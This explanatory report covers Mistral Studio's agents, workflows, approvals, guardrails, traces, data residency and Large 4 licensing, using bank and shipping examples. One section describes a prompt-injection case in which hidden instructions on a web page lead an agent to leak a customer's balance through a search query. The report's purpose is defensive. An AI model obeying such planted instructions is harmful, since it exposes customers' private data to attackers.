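A conversation in Vibe is probably enough for a clerk who approves three shipments a day. Someone with 80 in a queue will want to sort and compare them, which makes an app worth the extra work. CMA CGM has gone further and built its own platform, MAIA, with Mistral. It began rolling MAIA out to nearly 80,000 employees in June 2026.

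Signing in to an app or to Vibe does not determine whose permissions a workflow uses. A company may want a workflow to read only files that the employee who started it can open. Mistral allows workflows to act on an employee's behalf only in what it calls a hardened deployment, where the company restricts who can register workflows. Without that restriction, anyone who could add a workflow might use it to read colleagues' files.

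### Choosing between an agent, a workflow and an app

Mistral recommends agents for open-ended work, workflows for fixed rules, and apps when people need to review results, give feedback or approve an action. A process can combine all three. None of them is necessary for a single call to a model.

The advice about apps is a little too broad. Cargo release needs a person's approval, but a workflow can get that approval through Vibe. The better reason to build an app is that people need a screen designed for their work.

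Choosing between an agent and a workflow is harder when a routine case can turn into a serious one, as customer complaints often do. At CMA CGM, which handles more than 54 million customer requests a year, AI-assisted agents answer tracking questions and pass complex cases to staff.

Suppose a customer writes that a container is a week late and asks when it will arrive. A workflow could look up the ship and send the new date. But the container holds refrigerated medicines, and its temperature log has a 14-hour gap that the customer has not noticed. The case may therefore also involve spoiled medicine and a large insurance claim.

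A workflow that sorted complaints by the first email would treat this one as routine and reply with the date. An agent might check the temperature log, or it might stop once it had found the date, since the customer asked only for that. Using an agent for every request would also cost more, and an agent with enough freedom might promise compensation that the company does not owe.

Mistral's documentation suggests choosing separately for each part of a process, which works much better here. A workflow can start by looking up the booking named in the complaint. If the container is refrigerated, fixed code checks the temperature log, whatever the email says. If the log has a gap, the workflow starts an agent to investigate, because the next useful step depends on what the agent finds. An employee then reads the agent's report, perhaps in an app, and decides what to tell the customer and whether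 to offer money. Most complaints never reach the agent, so the company pays for it only where it may help.

This design catches only dangers that somebody anticipated or that a model flags in a general check for anomalies. At CMA CGM's volume, if one request in 10,000 became serious in a way that neither the rules nor the model detected, the company would miss 5,400 a year. When staff find such a case, they can use Studio's record of the run to see why the workflow treated it as routine, then add a rule without retraining the model.

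## Approvals, guardrails, traces and evaluations

An agent that looks into late containers can promise a customer compensation only if it can write to the customer and nothing stops the message. Mistral gives companies four ways to prevent such promises.

| Means | How it works | For the container agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Limits the tools, data and systems an agent can reach | The agent can read bookings but has no tool for sending email |
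| Guardrail | A fixed rule blocks a forbidden call | The agent can send email, but only to colleagues |
| Approval | The call waits until someone allows or denies it | An employee reads each message before it goes out |
| Hook | The developer's own code runs at a set point in the agent's run | Code stops the agent after three messages to one customer |

Permissions are the most dependable control because a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. They are also the least selective, since an agent without email can't send harmless messages either. Approvals let a company allow risky calls one at a time, but someone has to review each one.

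Mistral uses "guardrail" for two different checks. For managed agents, a guardrail is a rule that blocks a tool call. The guardrails in Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* score text sent to a model for several kinds of harmful content and refuse the request if a score is too high. They check only the input, so they would give a bank some protection against abusive messages but would not restrict anything its agent does. Developers can also choose to refuse requests whenever the moderation service fails, which seems right for a bank.

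### The order of checks on one call

Mistral's payment review agent, which investigates the €9,800 transfer, makes only one call that changes anything: it opens a case file. If the bank uses all four means, the call goes through these stages:

1. Permissions determine whether the agent has the tool at all. The developers must have given it the tool for opening cases, and no administrator may have switched that tool off.
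2. The model requests the call, and the guardrails check it. Mistral says they act "before any hook or tool runs". If bank policy forbids the agent to open cases about the bank's own staff, such a call ends here.
3. Hooks and approvals can each stop the call before the tool runs.
4. The tool runs. The bank's case system still applies its own permissions, so the call fails if the agent's account may not open cases there.
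5. Further hooks can run once the step has finished, for example to update a progress bar.

If a hook can change the details of a call, developers should test how hooks and approvals interact in stage 3. Otherwise an analyst might approve one version of the call while the tool receives another.

Hooks are the most general of the four because they can contain any code. One of Mistral's examples counts an agent's calls in each turn and stops it from repeating the same one too many times. Another checks the format of the final answer and makes the agent correct any errors. Like workflow code, a hook in a deployed agent may run again after a crash, so it should use Mistral's helper functions for values such as the current time.

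### What the analyst approves

The agent reads the alert and four other sources without approval. The turn then stops for approval before the agent can open the case. In Mistral's illustration, the analyst's app shows a one-sentence description of the transfer, with buttons to approve or deny. The analyst approves, the tool opens the case, and the agent returns its review. If the analyst had refused, the tool would not have run. Approvals in the older Conversations API work the same way, according to Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*.

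A deployed agent waits one hour for the answer by default, even if the analyst's app is closed. A bank that wants Friday evening's requests to wait until Monday has to raise both this limit and the session's time limits.

Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, a tutorial for Microsoft's agent platform, warns that teams use "human approval" for very different things. One team posts a card in a chat, but no program is waiting for the reply. Another lets the calling program fill in a field that marks the request as approved. Bertram counts a step as an approval only if the run stops and resumes only when an identified person decides. Mistral's agent does stop, but Mistral lets either a person or the customer's own code answer, which is useful for routine requests. For the case file, the bank must make sure that its app identifies the analyst and that no code answers in the analyst's place.

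The request in the example also contains rather little information. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but not whether it is true. If the transfer is 8.5 times the customer's largest recent payment, that payment was about €1,150, and ordinary code can check this against the account. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a comparable example about money laundering, includes such a check. In it, the model can only read records and propose an assessment, code checks the model's main claims against separate calculations, and a qualified person decides whether drafting a report may begin.

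Neither design deals with an agent that wrongly decides a payment is harmless. Approvals can't catch this mistake, because the payment agent would never ask to open a case. For a bank looking for money laundering, this is probably the worse mistake, so analysts should also review a random sample of the alerts for which the agent opened no case.

### Web search after reading private data

Mistral's documentation includes an example of another bank agent, which answers customers' questions and can read their accounts and search the web. The agent loses access to web search once it has read private data.

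This prevents private data from leaking through search queries, a risk that is easy to overlook because people think of search as a way to get information. Suppose a customer asks why the bank refused her a mortgage. The agent reads her account, finds that she is €14,200 behind on a loan, and searches for her name, the amount and the relevant law. An outside search company now has her name and details of her debt, even though nobody attacked the bank and the agent searched only to answer her question.

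An attacker could also cause the leak deliberately. A web page that the agent reads early in the conversation might contain hidden instructions to look up the customer's balance and include it in a later search that leads to the attacker's site. With the rule in place, the agent may still read the balance, but it can't search after that.

A fixed permission can't express this rule, because whether a search is safe depends on what the agent did earlier. The ban has to last for the rest of the session, not just the turn, because the harness sends the model the whole conversation every time. It also has to cover any other way the attacker could get data out, such as having the agent email strangers or pass the customer's details to a subagent that can search.

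A drawback of the rule is that an agent that has read a customer's account can't then look up today's mortgage rates for that customer. Developers can have the agent search first and read the account afterwards, or give it a tool that fetches the rates from one fixed address and accepts no free text.

### Subagents and administrators

When an agent starts subagents, their approval requests go to the same place as its own. In one of Mistral's examples, a lead agent starts a tester and a documentation writer, and a single policy on the lead's session handles requests from all three. If the policy leaves some requests to a person, the program gets one list of all pending requests, however many levels of subagents there are.

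A single policy saves developers from writing one for every subagent, but it can be too crude. If it allows any shell command because the tester subagent works in an isolated sandbox, it may also allow commands from a subagent that works on a real server. Developers should base the policy on what a call could damage as well as on the tool's name.

Administrators can set limits that individual developers cannot override, either for the whole organisation or for one workspace. Mistral gives the example of a finance workspace that can reach internal data but not the open web, while engineers have both developer tools and the internet. If the finance team can manage without web search, blocking the open web is a simpler defence against the mortgage leak than a rule about what the agent has read. If it can't, administrators can restrict which websites Mistral's search may reach.

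They can switch off all of a connector's tools that write data, or just one, such as `delete_file`. The outside system's permissions still apply, so switching on a SharePoint tool, for example, doesn't give employees access to files they couldn't already open in SharePoint.

An automated nightly job that runs with the API key of the employee who wrote it may be able to reach everything that employee can. Mistral lets companies restrict an API key to the connectors shared in a workspace, which excludes the employee's private ones. A job can also run under a service account, which doesn't belong to any person and can have narrower permissions of its own.

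### Traces

These controls act before or during a call, while traces help developers find out afterwards what went wrong. Studio records traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, so many other monitoring tools can read them too. Each turn of a deployed agent produces one trace, made up of spans. A span covers a single call to a model or a tool and includes its input, output, duration and token count. If the model requested one tool at a time, the payment review would have 13 spans, six for the tools and seven for the model, which has to run once more to write the answer.

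Suppose the agent misses a recipient who is on a sanctions list. The final answer might not show why, so the developer opens the span for that check. If the tool found no match because the agent misspelled the name, the search needs to allow for other spellings. If the tool returned a match and the model didn't act on it, the developer should change the prompt or, better, have code flag the match.

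Traces contain whatever the tools returned, which at a bank includes clients' records. Mistral offers software that removes passwords and personal details from spans before the spans leave the customer's environment.

Mistral offers traces and evaluations only on its Enterprise tier. Customers on cheaper plans can still deploy agents and get a record of each session's messages, tool calls and results, but they would have to find or build their own tools for searching and comparing many runs. A small company that can't easily see what its agents did has less control over them than a large one, even if both run the same model.

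### Testing a change before release

In an offline evaluation, a team runs an agent, workflow or prompt on a set of test cases and scores the results. The cases can come from real traces, so a past failure can become a test case. An agent under test should use imitations of the company's systems, as Mistral's payment example does, because otherwise every test would open real case files.

Suppose the bank has 100 old alerts, and its analysts have established that 20 were suspicious and 80 harmless. The team wants to compare the current prompt, version A, with version B, which adds the sentence "If in doubt, ask to open a case." The results might look like this:

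| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts where the agent asked to open a case | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless alerts where it asked anyway | 8 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Alerts handled correctly | 88% | 79% |
| Requests the analysts must read | 24 | 39 |

Version A is more accurate overall, but it misses four suspicious payments, while version B misses one. The bank would probably prefer version B, even though it gives analysts 15 more requests to read. With only a goal for overall accuracy, the bank would have kept version A. A team can set a separate goal for each score, such as catching at least 18 of the 20 suspicious payments, and Studio marks each goal as passed or failed.

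A difference of three alerts out of 20 could easily be luck. Mistral's software can run every case several times to show how much the model's answers vary. Repeated runs don't make up for having only 20 suspicious alerts, so the bank should add more of them before it relies on the result. If version B still does better, the team can switch the agent to it without redeploying the code, and switch back if something goes wrong.

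Studio doesn't require any of this. A workflow that nobody has evaluated "still deploys".

### Scoring live work with a model

Test cases become outdated as customers and criminals change their behaviour, so Studio also offers online evaluations, in which a model judges real runs. The developer selects some of the traffic, writes a prompt for the judging model and chooses the form of its answer, such as yes or no. For the payment agent, the question might be "Does every claim in the review match a record that the agent read?"

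The judge works on traces after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a bad action, but it can show that something has changed. If unsupported claims rise from 2% of reviews to 9% in the week after a new prompt is introduced, the team can start by checking that prompt.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both use the same model. When Mistral tested Agentic Search, it calibrated its judge against human judgements, and a bank should do the same. The bank's analysts could mark 100 reviews and see how often the judge agrees. They should check agreement on the bad reviews separately, because if only five are bad, a judge that approves everything will still agree with the analysts 95% of the time.

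### Does approving every step make an agent safe?

BNP Paribas says in Mistral's November announcement that its AI systems run "some of our most sensitive processes". A company might want a person to approve every step an agent takes in such work.

Requiring approval for every tool call creates too many requests. If a bank gets 1,000 alerts a day and the agent makes six tool calls for each, analysts have 6,000 requests to answer. At 20 seconds each, that is more than 33 hours of work a day, nearly all of it spent on letting the agent read records. People who approve thousands of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them closely. Psychologists call this tendency to trust automated systems too much automation bias, and have long studied it in pilots and others.

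Even an attentive reviewer can miss a danger that comes from a combination of steps. In the mortgage example, reading the customer's account and searching the web are each reasonable requests. A reviewer who judges them separately could approve both, especially if the screen doesn't show what the agent has already read.

Phillippi and Cui report in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* that agents cut the time staff at the payments company Stripe spent on each compliance review by 26%, while people kept the final decision. The agents also earned helpfulness ratings above 96%. This is good evidence that staff find such agents useful, in a company whose compliance teams review thousands of transactions a day. But neither figure measures how often reviewers caught an agent's mistake. Reviews could be faster because the agent gathers the documents, because people check less, or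 both.

A company could have other agents do some of the checking, but each agent may leave it to the others, and agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems. A company that uses Studio's subagents this way should make one of them explicitly responsible for safety.

Defenders of approvals can reply that these are arguments against too many approvals, and that a few in the right places would work much better. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person before actions with side effects, such as cancellations, edits and shell commands, and leaving other checks to software. Mistral's payment example does the same, allowing five reads without approval and requiring approval once. At 1,000 alerts a day, the analysts would have at most 1,000 requests to review. In the 33 hours it would take to approve everything, they could spend two minutes on each request,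 long enough to look at the account history.

This reply is largely right, but it depends on knowing which calls are risky. A rule that lets agents read freely and stops them only before they change something would have allowed the mortgage search. Companies should therefore use guardrails or permissions to block anything an agent must never do, and save approvals for decisions that need judgement and that the reviewer has enough information to make.

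Companies should also test their reviewers. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. A bank could likewise add a few false requests each week, such as one that names the wrong customer, and count how many its analysts deny. If the analysts approve most of the false requests, the approval step provides little protection, and the bank should give them fewer requests to review or better information.

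## Control over data and infrastructure: what runs where

The approvals and traces that help a bank supervise its agents also contain its customers' data. Mistral stores many of these records, and how much it can read depends on which parts of Studio the bank runs itself.

In November, Mistral told customers they could deploy agents, workflows and apps "wherever you choose". In practice, they have less choice about where to run apps and orchestration, the service that schedules steps and records their progress.

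### Who runs each part

Mistral documents one kind of self-hosting in detail, a hybrid in which the customer runs the workers and Mistral runs the orchestration. Mistral also sells separate installations that run in the customer's own environment, but documents them in far less detail.

| Part of Studio | Mistral's cloud | Hybrid | Separate installation in a VPC | Separate installation on own servers |
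|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral | Mistral or customer | Customer | Customer |
| Workers | Mistral | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Orchestration | Mistral | Mistral | Probably customer | Probably customer |
| Apps | Mistral | Mistral | Unclear | Unclear |
| Traces | Mistral | Mistral | Probably customer | Probably customer |
| Company documents | Mistral | Mistral or customer | Customer | Customer |

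The last two columns differ in who owns the machines. In a VPC, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft owns them, which matters if a court orders that provider to hand over data.

In the hybrid deployment, the customer runs the workers while Mistral "keeps durability, scaling, and observability", according to Mistral AI's *Self-host workflows*. Mistral AI's *Deployments* explains that each worker connects to Mistral and requests tasks. A bank's security team should like this, because Mistral doesn't need a way into the bank's network.

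The bank still depends on Mistral. If the orchestration service failed, or Mistral closed the bank's account, the workers would stop receiving tasks and payment reviews would stop, even if every machine in the bank's data centre was working.

Customers can run agents on their own machines. But Mistral runs its hosted sandboxes on its own cloud and says the local ones are for development and automated testing. If a self-hosted agent edits files in a hosted sandbox, those files leave the customer's network.

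Mistral's documentation is inconsistent about where apps run. Mistral states in its main Studio guide that "apps run on Mistral Cloud", but elsewhere it describes self-hosting as a way to run "agents, workflows, and apps on your own infrastructure, with Mistral orchestration". The first statement is probably correct, because Mistral has published self-hosting guides for agents and workflows, but its deployment guides for apps cover only its own cloud.

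A bank that wants to host its analysts' review screen on its own servers can build an ordinary web application and connect it to Studio through Mistral's API. Its developers would then have to provide their own sign-in and access controls, which a Studio app includes.

### One customer record in a hybrid set-up

Suppose a bank runs its workers in its own VPC but uses Mistral's orchestration and Mistral-hosted Large 4. A workflow reviews a transfer by a customer, Javier Soto. His record contains his name, email address and account number, along with a note from his branch that he is getting divorced and buying a flat in Dubai.

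1. The bank's monitoring system starts the workflow with Soto's customer number. Mistral receives the number and gives the first task to a worker in the bank's VPC.
2. The worker reads Soto's record from the bank's database. The record is still inside the bank's network.
3. The worker returns the record as the result of the activity, and Mistral adds it to the run's history.
4. In the next activity, a worker sends the record to the model and asks whether the note explains the transfer.
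5. The model's answer mentions the divorce. The worker returns the answer, which also goes into the history.
6. The worker sends Mistral a trace of the run, including the prompt and the answer.

Mistral therefore receives the contents of Soto's record in the history, the prompt and the trace. According to Mistral AI's *Encryption*, it stores the history in cleartext by default, so it can read the contents. When Mistral AI launched Workflows in April, it told customers that "Your data and business logic stay within your perimeter." This is true of the workflow's code and of data that a worker reads but doesn't pass on, but not of anything an activity returns, unless the bank changes the default.

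If the bank turns on payload encryption, its workers encrypt inputs and results with a key before sending them, so Mistral stores text that it cannot read. But Studio then shows only a placeholder for each encrypted item, so developers who want to know why the workflow cleared Soto's transfer cannot see the data there. In partial mode, they can encrypt the name and the note but leave the amount readable. Any field they forget to mark, though, goes to Mistral unencrypted.

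The bank also has to protect the encryption key, because anyone who obtains it can read the data. When the bank replaces the key, the workers need the old one until earlier runs have finished. If Mistral runs the workers, the key has to be available on Mistral's machines. Encryption would still help if someone stole the database, but the bank would have to trust Mistral not to use the key.

Payload encryption doesn't protect the prompt, because the model has to process it unencrypted. To keep Mistral from learning about Soto's divorce, the bank must either leave the note out of the prompt or run the model itself, which requires expensive hardware.

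Mistral's software redacts traces before they leave the worker. The default setting looks for patterns such as email addresses, card numbers and access keys, according to Mistral AI's *Data redaction*. It would remove Soto's email address but probably leave his name and the divorce. Mistral calls redaction "a safety net, not a guarantee". A strict setting erases most prompt and answer text, which makes the trace much less useful to a developer. Mistral keeps traces for 30 days, according to Mistral AI's *Distributed tracing*.

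The simplest protection is to send less data. In step 3, the worker could return only Soto's customer number, and the next activity could read the record from the bank's database again. The history would then contain the number and the model's answer. Payload offloading also sends less, by keeping large data in the bank's own storage. But by default Mistral AI moves a marked field there only if it is larger than 1 MB, so a short customer record would stay in the history unless the bank lowered that threshold.

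Mistral's encryption guide covers workflows. A bank that self-hosts agents should ask whether it can also encrypt the agents' sessions, because a session includes every message and tool result.

### Is a fully separate installation for sale?

Mistral sells a self-hosted version of Studio, but only through its sales staff. In *Self-Deployment*, a guide to running its models, Mistral invites enterprises to get in touch about "a self-hosted AI Studio". In *Services*, it offers its software in a customer's own cloud or on the customer's premises, and promises that "Your data stays within your walls."

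The best evidence that customers run such installations comes from a security advisory. In March, Mistral AI (2026) listed the numbered releases of Studio that needed a repair and urged "on-premises customers" to install the repaired version, which a company using only Mistral's cloud would not need to do.

The terms are much less clear, since neither *Self-Deployment* nor *Services* gives a price, a minimum contract or a list of what the installation includes. Both predate the November release, so the separate installation may lack managed agents. It can't include apps if they run only on Mistral's cloud.

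Mistral is more explicit about its chat assistant. Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* says that the self-hosted version of Le Chat, the predecessor of Vibe, "runs entirely in your environment". A buyer of Studio should ask for the same commitment in the contract and test whether the installation keeps working without a connection to Mistral, since software that had to check its licence over the internet would still depend on Mistral.

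### BNP Paribas and ABANCA

BNP Paribas says it runs Studio on its own infrastructure, which could mean either a separate installation or the hybrid. With a separate installation, Soto's record would never have to reach Mistral, whereas in the hybrid BNP Paribas would run the workers and Mistral would keep the history. A separate installation seems more likely because the bank says it runs "Mistral Studio" itself, not just its workflows.

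ABANCA probably uses the hybrid arrangement. It sends prompts to Mistral AI for inference, and it was among the first users of Workflows in April, when Mistral AI described only one arrangement, in which it ran the orchestration itself. If ABANCA still uses that arrangement, its control over customer data depends heavily on what its developers put into prompts and whether they turned on encryption.

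If Mistral's services went offline for a day, ABANCA's workflows would stop at the next step that needed a model. BNP Paribas would be unaffected if it has a separate installation with its own copy of the model, but it would then have to buy the machines and employ people to keep them running. ABANCA leaves the most expensive part, running the model, to Mistral.

Like BNP Paribas, most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

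### Data residency, regional inference and sovereignty

European buyers often want to know where their data is stored and which governments can access it. Suppliers answer with several terms that sound alike but address different risks.

| Term | Meaning | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Stored data stays in a chosen country or region | Breaking rules on where a company may keep data | A foreign court may still have power over the company that stores it |
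| Regional inference | The model processes prompts in a chosen region | Breaking rules on sending data abroad for processing | Account details and other records may be elsewhere |
| Zero data retention | The supplier keeps prompts and answers only as long as it needs to produce the answer | A thief or a court obtaining old prompts | Other services, such as workflows, may keep copies |
| Sovereignty | The customer can decide how its AI works and keep it running without a foreign company's or government's permission | Losing the service through politics or a supplier's decision | Some foreign suppliers, such as chip designers, are very hard to replace |

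Mistral's ordinary API address comes with no commitment about location, according to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*. *Services* describes the hosted API as "hosted in the EU", but a bank with legal obligations should rely on *Regional inference*, which is more specific, and use the EU address. The EU address costs 10% more. If it serves Large 4, the price would be $0.77 per million input tokens and $2.31 per million output tokens. The EU address also uses data centres in EFTA countries, which include Switzerland and Norway, so a contract that requires processing inside the EU itself needs closer attention.

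Regional inference also doesn't cover batches, stored files or "Agents", a term that may refer only to Mistral's older Agents API. It covers only the model's processing, so usage data and account settings can be outside the region. Mistral AI reserves the right to make "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors elsewhere.

Zero data retention is a separate setting. Without it, Mistral keeps API prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor for abuse, according to the summary of its privacy policy in ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*. Customers must give reasons for requesting the setting, and Mistral approves or refuses "at our discretion", according to Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. The setting applies to stateless API calls, which don't need Mistral to store anything afterwards, according to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*. A workflow needs a stored history,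 so Mistral could delete Soto's prompt immediately and still have the answer about his divorce in that history.

Many European buyers worry most about US authorities getting access to their data, and none of these settings removes that risk. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data from a company under US jurisdiction even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. Using a European supplier reduces the risk, but Mistral also has operations in the United States, so its lawyers would have to say how far the act applies to it. A European supplier may also rent machines from an American one. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in an unofficial directory, lists Google Cloud in Ireland as the main provider of Mistral's inference. That may be out of date now that Mistral has its own data centres, and a bank should check the company's official list of subcontractors.

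With payload encryption, a court that ordered Mistral or its cloud provider to hand over the history would get only unreadable text. The bank can still receive such an order itself if it does business in the United States.

Mistral AI defines sovereignty as control over the models a customer uses, where they run, the computing capacity behind them and the value they create. Studio still relies on American companies in several places. Mistral's own cloud builds agents and workflows from code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Payload offloading directly supports only the storage services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

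The chips are the hardest part to replace. Mistral trained Large 4 on chips from NVIDIA, an American company, and a bank that runs the model itself will probably need NVIDIA chips too. US export rules wouldn't normally stop a European company from using chips it had already installed, but they could keep it from buying more. A bank that moves Studio from a cloud to its own servers would still face this risk. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on AI chip exports that would have applied to several EU countries, including Poland, though it dropped them in May.

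### Two security advisories from 2026

The March 2026 security advisory described a flaw in the part of Studio that handles files. The software did not filter requests properly, so an attacker could reach files that should have been off limits. Mistral AI rated the flaw's severity 7.0 out of 10. According to the rating details, an attacker needed no account and could read data but not change it.

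A bank with its own installation had some protection if attackers couldn't reach its network, but it remained vulnerable until its staff installed the repaired version. On Mistral's cloud, Mistral would have installed it. A company that controls its own infrastructure has to do this work itself, so one that is slow to install updates might be safer on Mistral's cloud.

The second incident affected software that Mistral's customers install on their own machines. In May 2026 a worm spread through TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages whose main components get tens of millions of downloads a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages* (2026). As a result, malicious versions of Mistral's developer packages were published.

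The JavaScript versions didn't work, because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version worked. When a program on a Linux machine loaded it, the package downloaded a second program that searched for passwords and access keys, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The package was available for about three hours. Mistral traced the incident to a developer's device and found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure".

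That finding should do little to reassure customers, because the malicious package ran on any machine that had installed it. A bank that kept every worker in its own data centre could still have lost its passwords. It might also have lost its encryption key, because workers now use the affected Python package to encrypt payloads.

The bank could have taken sensible precautions without trusting Mistral any less. A company can wait a few days before installing new versions of outside software, since someone has often noticed any problem by then. It can also let its workers connect only to Mistral and the systems they need, which would have stopped the malicious package from downloading the program that stole passwords.

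## Control over the model: what the weights and licence allow

ABANCA depends on Mistral to run its model, but a bank can avoid that dependence by downloading Mistral Large 4 and running it on its own machines. When Mistral released the weights, it promised customers "the power to own, customize, and control their AI".

"Owning" a model could mean several different powers, and the weights provide some of them more fully than others.

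| Power | What a bank with the weights can do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Process prompts without sending them to anyone | Suitable hardware and staff |
| Inspect it | Test it on any input and examine its internal calculations | The training data, to check what the model learned from |
| Adapt it | Train it further on the bank's own documents | Mistral's data and training code, to repeat the original training |
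| Keep it | Use the same version for as long as it likes | Newer versions, to get Mistral's corrections |
| Offer it to others | Build it into products | Mistral's agreement, to sell access to the model itself |

### Inspecting and keeping a copy

A bank with the weights can run a million test prompts without asking Mistral, and record what happens in each layer of the network. But the weights don't include a list of the documents Mistral used in training, so if Large 4 does well on a public test of financial knowledge, the bank can't tell for certain whether the questions were in the training data.

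Liesenfeld (2025) criticised Mistral for releasing its previous large model, Large 3, without its training data, arguing that without documented data, "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". The European Open Source AI Index's entry for the model, *Mistral Large 3*, lists no information about its pretraining or fine-tuning data.

Liesenfeld overstates his argument about performance, because a bank can measure accuracy on its own old alerts, which were never public. His argument about compliance is more convincing. A regulator might ask whether the model learned from unlawfully collected personal data, and the bank couldn't answer from the weights. Mistral plans to publish a detailed technical report on Large 4, which may describe the data, but an outsider would need the data itself to check the description.

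Open weights let companies keep a copy of a model after Mistral retires it from its hosted service, which it does under a published lifecycle policy. Mistral says it released Large 2 in July 2024 and retired the hosted version on 30 March 2025, but it still links to the weights. Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample says in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) that open weights let companies build cybersecurity defences without fearing that the model will suddenly disappear. Banks also have reason to want a stable model, since they have to retest their agents whenever the model changes.

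A copy of the model that never changes also keeps its faults. Mistral found during the preview that Large 4 could help people carry out real cyberattacks, and it plans to update the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that anyone who runs the weights gets these updates only by installing a new version.

### The licence of Large 4

When Mistral opened the preview on 6 October, its documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon", according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Three weeks later Mistral published the model under a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. It is a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that is short and permissive.

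Anyone may use, copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, including for commercial purposes, according to the Japanese news report *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Anyone who redistributes it must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence has no revenue threshold, so large companies such as BNP Paribas have the same rights as start-ups.

The main restriction applies to "model as a service" businesses. These give outsiders access to a model through an API or another hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company that runs such a business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral before it uses Large 4 commercially. Selling a product that uses the model for specific features doesn't count as model as a service, and neither does passing requests to a model that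 somebody else runs.

For a bank, this might work out as follows:

- Staff use Large 4 to review payments. The bank needs no further licence.
- The bank's mobile app uses Large 4 to explain card charges. This is also free, because customers can't use the model for anything else.
- The app includes an assistant that answers whatever customers type. This is less clear. According to Cornelißen, the licence doesn't define when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", so the bank should ask Mistral first.
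- The bank's IT subsidiary sells smaller banks access to Large 4 through an API. It needs a licence from Mistral.

The IT subsidiary could also create a problem for its parent. Cornelißen reads the clause as covering every commercial use by a company with a model-hosting affiliate, which could include the parent's own payment reviews. But Cornelißen and 日本時事新聞 also describe internal use as free. A banking group with such a subsidiary should get Mistral to confirm in writing whether the clause covers its internal use.

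The hosting restriction also affects banks that don't host models for others, because a bank that wants another company to run Large 4 has to find one that Mistral has licensed. Microsoft offers the model on its Foundry service, so Mistral isn't the only choice. The bank can also rent GPUs from a cloud provider and run the weights itself.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has a milder rule for its open-weight model Kimi K3. It requires a separate agreement only from companies whose group revenue reaches $20 million, so a small hosting firm could sell access to Kimi K3 without asking but would need Mistral's permission to do the same with Large 4. Because of Mistral's restriction, *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls Large 4 "open weights" and not open source in the strict sense.

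### What earlier licences let a bank do

Mistral has changed its terms repeatedly, and a bank's rights depend on which model it downloaded.

| Model | Release | Licence | What a large bank may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Mistral AI Research License | Research only, unless Mistral agrees to more |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Run it, adapt it, sell products that use it, and host it for others |
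| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT, with an exception for high-revenue companies | Probably nothing without a separate agreement |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Everything it may do with Large 3, except sell access to the hosted model |

The research licence for Large 2 also covers what the model writes. Anyone who wants to use the model, a modified version or "an Output" for a purpose the licence doesn't expressly authorise must ask Mistral for permission, which it may refuse. A bank that downloaded Large 2 could therefore keep the file after March 2025, but it couldn't use the model for payment reviews without Mistral's agreement.

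Large 3 has the most generous terms. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Anyone who redistributes the model must keep certain notices, so Microsoft slightly oversimplifies when it tells customers that they can fine-tune the model freely and use it commercially "without attribution requirements". The notice requirement doesn't affect a bank that only uses Large 3 internally.

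The licence for Medium 3.5 is easy to mistake for the standard MIT License. ConductAtlas' *Modified MIT License for Open Weights* gives the licence's name but no revenue limit. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers its coding model Devstral 2, grants no rights to companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. If Medium 3.5 has the same limit, its licence excludes every large bank, including BNP Paribas, which takes in about €4 billion a month.

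Each licence applies only to its own model. Mistral could release the successor to Large 4 under a research-only licence, or not release its weights at all. A bank with Large 4 would still have a working model, but it might gradually fall behind its competitors.

### Memory and hardware

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, and a server normally keeps all of them in its GPUs' memory. They take up 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1.05 TB at 8 bits and 0.53 TB at 4 bits. Storing the parameters in fewer bits, which is called quantisation, rounds their values and can make the model less accurate.

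Mistral publishes a standard version and a smaller one in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips. NVFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per parameter. If the whole model used this format, it would take up about 0.59 TB.

| Server | GPU memory | Left over with 8-bit weights | Left over with NVFP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
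| Eight H100 | 0.64 TB | Too small | 0.05 TB |
| Eight H200 | 1.13 TB | 0.08 TB | 0.54 TB |
| Four B200 | 0.72 TB | Too small | 0.13 TB |
| Eight B200 | 1.44 TB | 0.39 TB | 0.85 TB |
| Eight B300 | 2.30 TB | 1.25 TB | 1.71 TB |

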